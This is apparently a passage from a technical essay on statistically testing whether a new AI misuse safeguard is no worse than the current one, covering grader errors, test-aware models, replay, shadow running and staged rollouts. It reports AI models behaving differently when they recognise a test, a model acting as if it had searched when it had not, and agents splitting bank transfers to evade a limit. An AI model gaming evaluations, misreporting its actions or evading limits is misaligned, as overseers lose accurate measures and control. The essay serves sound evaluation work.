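The overall gap is 2 points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is between 2.6 and 2.8 points, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap. Of the attacks that can succeed at all, the candidate lets through five times as many as the current safeguard, but it still passes with a margin of 3 points, and a larger test would only make the pass more certain.

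The lower end of the interval is above zero, so a developer who also rejects candidates for any statistically significant loss would have rejected this one. But the overall figures still wouldn't show that the candidate fails on half the hard prompts.

If a share *h* of the prompts is hard and the safeguards differ only on those, the overall gap is *h* times the gap on the hard prompts. If 5% of the prompts are hard, a 3-point margin permits a loss of 3/0.05, or 60 points, on them. Whether that matters depends on how often attackers send hard prompts. If half of real attempts were hard, the incumbent would let through 5% of all attempts and the candidate 25%.

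The prompts in a test set can stop being hard over time. Once developers have trained several generations of safeguards against the same kinds of attack, nearly every safeguard stops nearly all of those attacks, and the test set is *saturated*.

A test with weak attackers can also miss a worse safeguard. A comparison based only on Anthropic's reward programme would have missed the universal jailbreak that outside experts found. Attackers also need to adapt to the safeguard they are testing. A fixed list of attacks written for the incumbent favours the candidate, because nobody has tried to find the candidate's weaknesses. A fairer test gives red-teamers equal time against each safeguard and lets them change their approach after each attempt.

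### Models that recognise a test

A language model may refuse more often when it recognises that it is in a test. In the running example, 80% of harmful attempts succeed with no safeguard. Suppose the incumbent classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers that reach it and the candidate misses 9%. In real use, 4% of attempts succeed with the incumbent and 7.2% with the candidate, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. If extra refusals during the test reduce the success rate without a safeguard to 40%, the gap falls to 1.6 points, and the candidate can pass a test that allows it to be up to 2 points worse.

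*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research showing that leading models can tell test transcripts from real-use transcripts substantially better than chance. It also cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested causes it to refuse requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which awareness had little effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight reasoning models, and another in which it raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared continuations of a model's reasoning with and without a sentence about being in a test. Refusals were about 4 percentage points more common when the sentence mentioned a safety test,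 but the difference was under 1 point and not statistically significant when it mentioned a capabilities test. The paper cautions that the two groups of continuations probably differed in other ways too.

An effect of 4 points would hardly matter when both arms use the same model with different classifiers. The unprotected rate would fall from 80% to 76%, and the gap in the example would shrink from 3.2 points to about 3.0. The same effect would matter far more if the candidate were a newly trained version of the model and only that version recognised the test. The candidate would then look 4 points better in the test than in real use, which is twice the margin. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* raises a related worry that the measured improvement from training meant to stop models from scheming may partly reflect models that have learned to recognise tests.

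Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that what a model learns about evaluations in training may make it act more safely without any such remark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applied six ways of studying awareness to open models and found that the results barely agreed, so a low score on one measure doesn't rule out awareness. The paper recommends rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary use, and also making control edits that shouldn't change the answer.

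### Graders that miss failures

Most large tests use a language model or a classifier as the grader. Let *θ* be the true failure rate, *q*₁ the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and *q*₀ the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the failure rate that will be reported on average:

*θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

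If the grader makes errors at the same rates in both arms, the reported gap between the arms equals the true gap multiplied by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1. A grader that misses half the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one therefore halves the gap. The table gives an example in which 4% of attempts truly get past the incumbent and 7% get past the candidate.

| Grader | Incumbent's reported rate | Candidate's reported rate | Gap, in points | Ratio |
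|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4.0% | 7.0% | 3.0 | 1.75 |
| Misses half the harmful answers in both arms | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Flags a tenth of the harmless answers in both arms | 13.6% | 16.3% | 2.7 | 1.20 |
| Misses half the harmful answers, but only in the candidate's arm | 4.0% | 3.5% | −0.5 | 0.88 |

With a 2-point margin, the candidate should fail, but it could pass with the grader in the second row. With the grader in the last row, it looks better than the incumbent. These errors could arise if the two systems answer in different styles and the grader grades one style less accurately.

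Missed failures barely change the ratio, but false alarms distort it. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found the same pattern in simulations. Missed infections barely biased the estimated effect of a vaccine when they were equally common in both groups and there were no false positives. With 1% false positives, the estimate always moved noticeably towards no effect. False alarms are therefore a particular problem for a margin expressed as a ratio, although ratios suit rare failures for other reasons.

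Real graders can be much worse than the ones in the table. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated graders with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The first column of figures comes from the paper, and the other two follow from its results.

| Grader | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | How a true 3-point gap would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
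| Classifier trained for the task | 97.4% | 16% | 2.4 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.2 points |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger models with better instructions may do much better. The results still show that a developer can't assume a grader works just because its verdicts look reasonable. When the weaker Qwen model labeled an answer harmful, it was right 89% of the time.

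The classifier has the opposite weakness. Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, which was 83.5%. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are, and about 45% of the answers in this sample were harmful. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on a system with a true failure rate of 4%, it would report about 19%, and Gao's correction would lower that only to 16%. (Plain refusals are probably easier to grade than the answers in this sample, so the real error would likely be smaller.)

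False alarms also add up when testers count a prompt as broken if any of its many answers looks harmful. With 100 answers per prompt, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would count 63% of prompts as broken even if the safeguard never failed. Two very different safeguards could then get similar scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the attack that seemed most successful was the least successful after a correction for the grader's precision.

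A better correction uses answers that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ from such answers and uses them to correct the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead adjusts the limit that the measured rate has to meet. The developer can adjust a margin in the same way, by multiplying it by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1. If the grader misses half the harmful answers, the 2-point margin becomes 1 point, and the candidate with the measured gap of 1.5 points no longer passes.

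The correction increases the number of prompts the test needs, from 619 to about 1,860 in the running example if the grader misses failures at random. It also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both arms, so the developer should have people label answers from each arm to check this.

### When the earlier result no longer holds

Fleming, Krause and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccine trials*, explain constancy with an invented example. An established vaccine prevents 95% of cases in its two-month placebo trial, but only 88% over six months. Researchers then compare it for six months with a new vaccine that actually prevents 30% of cases.

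Suppose 100 people would fall ill without a vaccine, 12 would with the established vaccine, and 70 would with the new one, or 5.8 times as many as with the established vaccine. The researchers have no placebo group, so they assume the established vaccine still prevents 95% of cases, which would leave 5. Multiplying 5 by 5.8 gives about 29 cases for the new vaccine, so they conclude that it prevents 71% of cases, when it actually prevents 30%. They compared the two vaccines accurately, but their estimate was too high because the established vaccine now prevents only 88% of cases.

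Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, checked how well constancy holds in medicine. They collected 236 meta-analyses (combined results of similar trials) covering 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. In 58.5% of the meta-analyses, the effect tended to be smaller in later trials. When they used the combined result of the earlier trials to predict the result of the most recent one, each unit of effect in the earlier trials corresponded to 0.88 units in the latest (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.01).

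Duro and colleagues interpret this as a 12% decline. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the interval includes 1 and their model adjusts separately for the passage of time. The decline may also have little to do with the drugs. If researchers run a second trial only when the first has succeeded, the first will tend to overstate the effect, because luck helped it succeed.

When a safeguard is highly effective, losing a small part of its effect can greatly increase its failure rate. If the incumbent in the running example lost 12% of its 76-point effect, about 13% of attempts would succeed, more than three times as many as before.

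The effect can also shrink because people do better without the treatment, which Julious calls *placebo creep*. If better refusal training lowered the unprotected success rate from 80% to 30%, a classifier that still let through 4% of attempts would add 26 percentage points of protection instead of 76. The developer could then no longer cite 76 points as the classifier's effect.

### How the set-up changes the score

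Changing only the software around an AI model can change its measured safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four sets of questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals. Each model answered directly and through three *scaffolds*, programs that let a model work in several steps or divide a task among copies of itself. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112.

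Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the study's equivalence margin of 2 points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. In that scaffold, one call to the model splits a question into parts, other calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the intermediate calls answered a different kind of question.

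In a separate experiment, switching the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended changed safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. Gringras scored each format differently, so these changes don't show that the models became more or less safe. But a developer who tested the incumbent in one format and the candidate in another could easily get a gap many times the size of a 2-point margin from the method alone.

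Averages hid much of the variation. On the flattery questions, the task-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The study tested general model behaviour rather than safeguards against misuse, and Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build much of the software that tested it. The results are still a good reason to test a safeguard in the set-up where it will run.

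Smaller details can also affect the results. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the same study, government testing bodies in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how their software read the answers and the maximum answer length it allowed.

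### How a new grader changes the score

Developers also replace their graders. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three language models score the same research proposals. One new version was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. Another seemed stricter on a specially chosen set of proposals, but the shift was smaller and uncertain on the wider pool.

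The third, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few might not have noticed anything wrong. It didn't give most items the same score when it graded computer code.

Results from grading research proposals may not carry over to grading harmful answers, and three grader upgrades are too few to show how often graders fail. But a developer who grades the incumbent safeguard with an old version of the grader and the candidate with a newer, more lenient one will make the candidate look safer. Regrading both safeguards with the new version won't help if it gives almost everything the same score, because any two safeguards will then look equally safe.

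Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 gradings before a new version of the grader goes into use. If its scores have bunched together, the developer should not use it. If it ranks items differently from the old version, the developer should regrade the old results. If only the general level of the scores has changed, a simple adjustment is enough. The check has to use the kind of material the grader will judge.

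### A weakened safeguard that the test must catch

The most direct way to check whether a test can detect a worse safeguard is to include one in the test. In the running example, the developer could make a copy of the incumbent that is switched off for one prompt in 19, chosen at random. If 80% of attempts succeed without protection, the copy's failure rate should be about 8%, 4 percentage points higher than the incumbent's. The developer would then run the copy as an extra arm, on stored prompts in a closed environment, without telling the graders which arm is which.

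Testing a deliberately weakened copy of the safeguard can reveal several faults in the test. If the attacks are so weak that only 5% would succeed without protection, a copy that ignores one prompt in 19 raises the success rate by about 0.05 points and looks as good as the original. If the grader misses half the harmful answers, the planned loss of 4 points appears as 2.

The developer should require clear evidence that the weakened copy is worse than the incumbent. Failing the non-inferiority test isn't enough, since almost any safeguard would fail a very small test.

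A test that detects a planted weakness once may have done so by luck. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) planted a weakness in simulated data to check its method for finding conditions in which AI agents fail. Even in the larger of two settings, the method found and confirmed the weakness only 64.6% of the time.

Researchers who study monitoring systems sometimes plant a flaw in the model rather than in the safeguard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to mice that scientists give a disease in order to test treatments. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends building models that pursue sabotage or deception and checking whether the developer's controls detect them.

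Testers of security products also have to create failures on purpose. *SoK* (2026), which examines product testing under the Common Criteria security standard, notes that testers can stage some failures only on a modified version of the product. It adds that the product must reject bad input for the right reason. A device that rejects a forged certificate because of an unrelated error hasn't passed the test. Likewise, a classifier hasn't passed if its only "block" was a timeout.

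A planted weakness shows only that the test can detect weaknesses of that kind. Making the safeguard ignore prompts at random weakens it equally across all types of prompt, so a test could detect that weakness and still pass the candidate that misses half of the hard prompts. A developer can plant a second weakness that affects only one type of attack, but it can plant only weaknesses that someone has thought of.

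### A small unprotected arm

Where it is ethically acceptable, the developer can add a contained arm with no safeguard to confirm that the attacks work, as in the three-arm design. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a setup where testers relax safeguards inside a sandbox while an outer boundary prevents harm outside it. The no-safeguard arm also lets the developer measure the incumbent safeguard's effect again, rather than assume it has stayed constant since earlier tests.

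But the unprotected arm is a crude check when the incumbent is very effective. A test that can detect a gap of 76 points may not be able to detect one of 3. In the example with 100 hard prompts, most of the 1,900 easy ones might succeed without a safeguard. That would make the test look sensitive, but it would still miss the candidate's weakness. The arm also doesn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

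### Separate results for hard prompts

To protect against dilution, the developer can report hard prompts as a separate group, or *stratum*, with its own margin. If the safeguards disagree on 10% of hard prompts, ruling out a loss of 5 percentage points takes about 250 hard prompts. If 5% of ordinary prompts are hard, the developer would need about 5,000 ordinary prompts to find that many by chance, so collecting hard prompts deliberately is more efficient. To calculate an overall failure rate, the developer then has to weight each group by how common it is in real use.

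Testers need to decide which prompts are hard before they see how either safeguard performs. They could use prompts that got past a third safeguard, since choosing prompts that got past the existing safeguard would favour the new one.

The stratum can contain only kinds of difficulty people already know about, and it goes out of date. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) warns that people can adapt to a test once its rules are public, which is a reason to keep some groups of prompts hidden and refresh the others. The paper also found that superficial cues could change the verdicts of one AI model used as a safeguard. In a repeated test of another, GPT-5.6 Luna, adding such a cue changed verdicts by 0.00 points on average, but the interval, from −3.1 to +3.2, was too wide to rule out an effect larger than a 2-point margin.

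### Measuring the incumbent again

The developer should retest the incumbent alongside the candidate, with the same prompts, model, software and grader, rather than reuse the incumbent's old failure rate. Any changes since the earlier test then affect both results. If the incumbent's new result is very different from its old one, the developer should find out why before trusting the comparison.

An incumbent failure rate that matches earlier results is only weak reassurance. If the incumbent has become less effective but the new prompts are easier, the two changes can cancel out and leave the rate at 4%. Testing both safeguards side by side also doesn't correct faults that affect both arms equally, such as saturated prompts or a grader that misses half the failures.

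Fresh measurements also go out of date because developers retrain models and change the software around them, and attackers adapt to a safeguard after its release. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows mathematically that no finite test can rule out harmful behaviour that begins only after the system has passed.

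## Testing on real traffic

Unlike stored prompts, real traffic shows what people are sending now, but a live test can leave outsiders with weaker protection. The four main methods differ in how much they add to this risk.

| Method | Safeguard that acts on live requests | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past conversations | The incumbent | None, if the answers stay secure |
| Shadow running | The incumbent | None |
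| Comparing cases around a threshold | The incumbent | None, because the threshold already exists |
| Randomised staged rollout | The candidate, for some users | Whatever the candidate misses and the incumbent would have stopped |

### Replaying past conversations

A developer can take conversations that users had with the current system and check how a new one would have responded. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well this predicts behaviour after release. They studied new versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models rather than new safeguards, but the method is much the same. Their procedure, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

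1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in software as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and use it to forecast how often the new model will misbehave.
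5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the simplest comparison, they checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in the rate of each kind of misbehaviour.

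| Cases (one kind of content, one change of model) | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 right (92%) | 7 of 13 right (54%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 right (74%) | 16 of 27 right (59%) |

On the larger changes, Challenging Prompts was wrong in six of 13 cases, which is little better than chance. Three of the six errors concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction. The sample is small, however, and comes from only three changes of model.

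The simulation did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the team compared its predictions with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was not significantly better (*p* = 0.66).

Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so a method that does better on the ones that do is still useful.

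The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

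The team registered its forecasts in advance but revised them after GPT-5.4's release, before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it also corrected errors in both baselines. The simulation still predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but because of the late correction the team doesn't treat that result as confirmed.

Replay has a clear advantage with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to 5.4%.

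Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. A third model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. The simulating model fooled it 11.6% of the time when it had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The second rate is about what guessing would give.

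### Replaying traffic through a safeguard

Replay is simplest for a classifier that reads only requests, because the stored request is the same whichever classifier reads it. If the classifier also reads answers, the developer must have the current model write new answers too.

In the running example, the ceiling of 6% is 1.5 times the incumbent's failure rate. The simulation was good at predicting the direction of changes that large. But its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.75, so if it forecast 4%, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 7%. The developer should therefore use replay mainly to compare the two safeguards on the same conversations, and be much more cautious about the absolute rates. The comparison is more reliable because many of the errors affect both safeguards and partly cancel.

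Replay can also measure how often real attacks would succeed without protection. The developer takes real requests that the incumbent blocked and runs them offline against the model with the safeguard switched off, in a closed environment so that nobody outside receives the answers. Reviewers first have to remove the harmless requests that the incumbent blocked by mistake. They also have to search the unblocked traffic for attacks that got past the incumbent, because a sample of blocked requests leaves those out.

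The stored conversations may not be typical of attackers. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allowed it to use their data for improving models, and it left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers' own software. A careful attacker could easily be in one of the missing groups. The safeguards in use at the time also shaped the conversations. If the incumbent blocked a request, the next message is a response to that block, and the attacker might have written something else if the candidate had been in use.

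Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but have not yet tried it.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's traffic. The team repeated its test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. The typical error in the predicted rates rose to a factor of 2.44. So public data are a usable but weaker substitute, at least for OpenAI's models, which also produced the conversations in WildChat.

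### Shadow running

In shadow running, the candidate safeguard checks live requests, but only the incumbent's decisions take effect. Compared with replay, the traffic is fresher and the load more realistic, so the developer also learns whether the candidate is fast enough and how often it crashes.

The log shows where the two safeguards disagree. Here is an invented example with a million messages:

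| Verdicts | Messages | Harmful, according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the message | 800 | Not needed for the comparison |
| Only the incumbent flags it | 200 | 60 |
| Only the candidate flags it | 500 | 30 |
| Neither flags it | 998,500 | Unknown |

Reviewers have to read only the 700 messages on which the safeguards disagree. If the candidate replaced the incumbent, it would let through 60 harmful messages that the incumbent stops and stop 30 that the incumbent lets through, so 30 more harmful messages per million would get through. It would also refuse 470 harmless messages that the incumbent accepts and accept 140 that the incumbent refuses, a net increase of 330 false refusals. If the developer kept both safeguards, the candidate would stop 30 more harmful messages but add 470 false refusals.

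The developer can't calculate either safeguard's failure rate without knowing how many harmful messages are in the last row of the table, and that number is hard to estimate by sampling. If the row contains 100 harmful messages, a random sample of 10,000 messages from it would include about one of them. The developer can still estimate the difference between the two failure rates from the messages on which the safeguards disagree.

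A more serious limitation is that users never react to the candidate. Attackers see only the incumbent's refusals, so they look for ways around the incumbent, not the candidate. This will usually make the candidate look better than it would be in service. Harmless users don't react to it either, so testers can't tell from the log whether they would rephrase a refused question, give up or leave for another product.

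When attackers can retry, a small difference in miss rates can also become a large difference in the share of attackers who succeed. Suppose the candidate misses 10% of attempts, the incumbent misses 4%, and each attacker stops after a success or five tries. If the tries are independent, about 41% of attackers get past the candidate and 18% get past the incumbent, so a gap of 6 percentage points in miss rates becomes a gap of more than 22 points in attackers' success rates. A shadow log can't fully capture this effect because an attacker who gets past the incumbent on the first try never makes the other four, so the developer can't see how that attacker would have done against the candidate.

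After the first message on which the safeguards disagree, the rest of the conversation is a poor guide to what the candidate would do. For example, if the current safeguard allowed the third message but the candidate would have blocked it, that block might have ended the conversation. If the candidate also flags the next ten messages, counting those flags would credit it with stopping ten more attacks that might never have happened. The developer can avoid this by comparing verdicts only up to and including the first disagreement in each conversation.

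OpenAI's replays also don't capture these reactions, because they regenerate only one answer. There is little direct evidence about how much the reactions matter. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but most of their conversations came from ordinary users, who have less reason than attackers to change their approach after a refusal. A developer should therefore run the candidate in shadow mode and also have red-teamers attack it directly.

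### Attempts and harm

When a block works well, so little harm gets past it that measuring the harm reveals little about the model's behavior. Suppose an AI agent attempts a forbidden action in 10% of its tasks and a block misses 1% of those attempts. In 10,000 tasks, the agent makes 1,000 attempts and 10 succeed. If a new model makes twice as many attempts, 20 will succeed. Even if both models attempted the action equally often, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 20 about one time in ten, so a developer who counts only successes could easily dismiss the change. Counting attempts would reveal the rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The rise matters because only the block stops these attempts from succeeding, and twice as much harm would follow if it failed.

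In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured attempts and effects separately. They gave two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, control of a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. One version of the bank's software blocked forbidden transfers, while another recorded them but let them go through. A third condition gave the models no tools, so they could only write about what they would do.

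Llama never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it broke them in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was worded. When the task required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs, and a forbidden transfer took effect in 41%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the block stopped nearly half of the unsafe attempts. The figures don't support this, because the 41% comes from the version of the bank that blocked nothing. The gap may simply come from how the runs were counted, since the paper gives their number as 50 in one place and 100 in another. If the 100 runs include both versions of the bank, only half of them allowed a transfer to go through, so a model that broke the rules 82% of the time in each version would complete 41 transfers. The experiment still usefully illustrates why attempts need to be counted separately,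 but it doesn't measure how much a block conceals.

Attempts are a fair substitute for harm only if the developer can see them all and they are about equally dangerous in the two groups. In one of the paper's examples, the agent split a $2,000 payment in two, which a check on the size of each transfer would miss. If a new model makes twice as many attempts but most are too clumsy to work, the count overstates the added risk. Because an agent may retry after a block, the developer should count tasks with at least one attempt rather than individual attempts.

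These conditions are easiest to meet when the developer compares two models behind the same block. The number of attempts is the wrong outcome for comparing two safeguards, because the developer needs to know what share of attempts gets through. Counting only the attempts each safeguard detects would be even worse, because a classifier that missed half the attacks would yield half the true count, making its traffic look safer.

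### Comparing cases around a threshold

A message that scores just above a classifier's threshold is likely to be very similar to one that scores just below it, but only one triggers a block. Comparing what happens after each is almost like running a small randomised trial, and the developer doesn't have to change anything for users. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this design on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement had two thresholds. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above the lower threshold, and deleted it and warned the user if it scored above the higher one.

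The score didn't fully determine whether a comment was deleted, because users could report a comment below the threshold and other systems could leave up one above it. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments deleted. Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 90% just above it. If commenters just below the threshold go on to break the rules 0.30 times on average and those just above it 0.23 times, the estimated effect of a deletion is −0.07/0.70, or 0.10 fewer violations.

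In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion led to about 0.95 fewer later comments that Facebook hid or deleted (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.59). Similar threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5 such comments. Most of the effect remained when the researchers left out comments by the person whose comment Facebook had deleted, so the deletion also changed how other people behaved. They found no clear effect in longer threads.

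In the week after a comment was deleted, users with no recent violations had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than those just below the threshold, who averaged 0.23. The users whose comments were deleted also posted less that week, but after four weeks only the drop in violations was still clear. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on anything the researchers measured.

Shadow running would have missed these reactions. An AI developer could use the same design to find out whether people whose requests score just above the existing safeguard's threshold stop asking, rephrase until they succeed, or move on to another harmful subject. Because some requests just below the threshold get answers, the developer could also see what happens when borderline requests aren't blocked.

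The design doesn't measure the effect of blocking requests far from the threshold. A plain request for a nerve-agent recipe should score far above it, and blocking that request might affect the sender very differently from a block near the threshold. The comparison may also understate the effect of a block. On Facebook, comments just below the deletion threshold were still eligible for hiding, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared deletion with hiding rather than with no action. Similarly, an AI developer may have another safeguard that acts on requests just below the classifier's threshold.

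Attackers can also reword a request until it gets through. Requests just below the threshold will then come disproportionately from persistent people, and will no longer be similar to those just above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used only each user's first comment near the threshold. Using only each user's first request near the threshold would help an AI developer too, but not against an attacker who practises on another account.

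When human moderators make the decisions, researchers can use the delay before the moderators act to measure the effect of their decisions. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) did this for ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, and found that removing a comment reduced its author's later rule-breaking but didn't cause other improvements in behaviour. This method doesn't work for a classifier that acts immediately.

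### A randomised staged rollout

None of these methods shows how people respond to the candidate when it replaces the current safeguard. To learn that, the developer has to deploy it for some users. In a staged rollout, the developer randomly assigns a small share of traffic, perhaps 5%, to the candidate and raises the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. Outsiders bear the risk without having agreed to it, so the candidate should pass its offline comparison first.

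The closest published advice is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines. It covers trials that measure how well people perform when some of them have access to an AI system, so not all of it applies to safeguards. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The paper recommends randomised trials where feasible and designs such as regression discontinuity otherwise. It also recommends that researchers register their plans in advance and state whether they are testing for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.

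The paper recommends a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. If a developer limited the chance of passing an unacceptable candidate to 0.5%, the running example would need about 1,170 paired prompts instead of 619. The extra prompts may be justified if they protect against a serious harm. But using the same threshold to decide whether to stop a rollout would be dangerous, because the developer would need very strong evidence of harm before acting.

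### Attackers who look for the weaker arm

The developer can randomise by message, by account or by group of linked accounts. If it assigns each message separately, an attacker who retries a blocked request will soon reach the other safeguard, and nobody can tell which safeguard shaped the attacker's behaviour. Assigning whole accounts keeps each person's experience consistent. But attackers can open several accounts, so it is safer to give the same safeguard to all accounts that share a payment method, device or organisation.

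Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit a randomised test of moderation. Even a small rollout can greatly increase harm if attackers can seek out the weaker safeguard. Suppose the incumbent misses 4% of harmful attempts, the candidate misses 10%, and the candidate handles 5% of traffic. If attackers don't seek out the candidate, 43 of every 1,000 attempts succeed, compared with 40 before the rollout. If they all manage to reach it, 100 succeed, as many as if the developer had moved all traffic to the candidate.

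A developer can announce that it runs such tests without revealing which accounts are in which arm. It should also check whether harmful attempts are concentrated in one arm. If the candidate's arm has 5% of the traffic, it should receive about 20 of every 400 harmful attempts, and 40 would be very hard to explain by chance. The developer has to count attempts with a detector that works the same way in both arms, because a candidate that flags more messages would otherwise seem to receive more harmful attempts.

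### Spillover between the arms

One arm of the trial can also affect the other. An attacker may discover a trick against the candidate and publish it, and the trick may work on the incumbent too. Both failure rates then rise, and the incumbent looks worse than it would have without the rollout. On Facebook, deleting one person's comment changed what others wrote in the same thread, so a trial that randomised commenters individually within a thread would have let each condition affect the other.

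When users influence one another, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising whole groups, such as teams or classes. A safeguard test could assign all of a company's employees to the same arm. Because people in a group tend to behave alike, randomising by group requires more users in total. It can't stop a publicly posted jailbreak from spreading between arms, so the developer should also watch for the same attack appearing in both within a short time.

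The paper's main analysis is *intention-to-treat*, which counts people in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, but it can hide a difference in a non-inferiority test. If the candidate's failure rate is 3 percentage points higher but the incumbent handles 30% of the attempts by people assigned to the candidate, the measured gap shrinks to 2.1 points. The paper recommends a second analysis that corrects for this crossover, and a developer should require the candidate to pass both.

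### Changes during the rollout

The model behind the safeguards may change before the rollout ends. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe how companies that host models update them without changing the version name. Their examples include three bugs at Anthropic in 2025, one of which sent up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong place. In their own small test, with 25 prompts, the same model wrote a database function that passed every check one day and a version that failed one check the next. They suspect an unannounced update, although ordinary variation between answers could also explain the difference.

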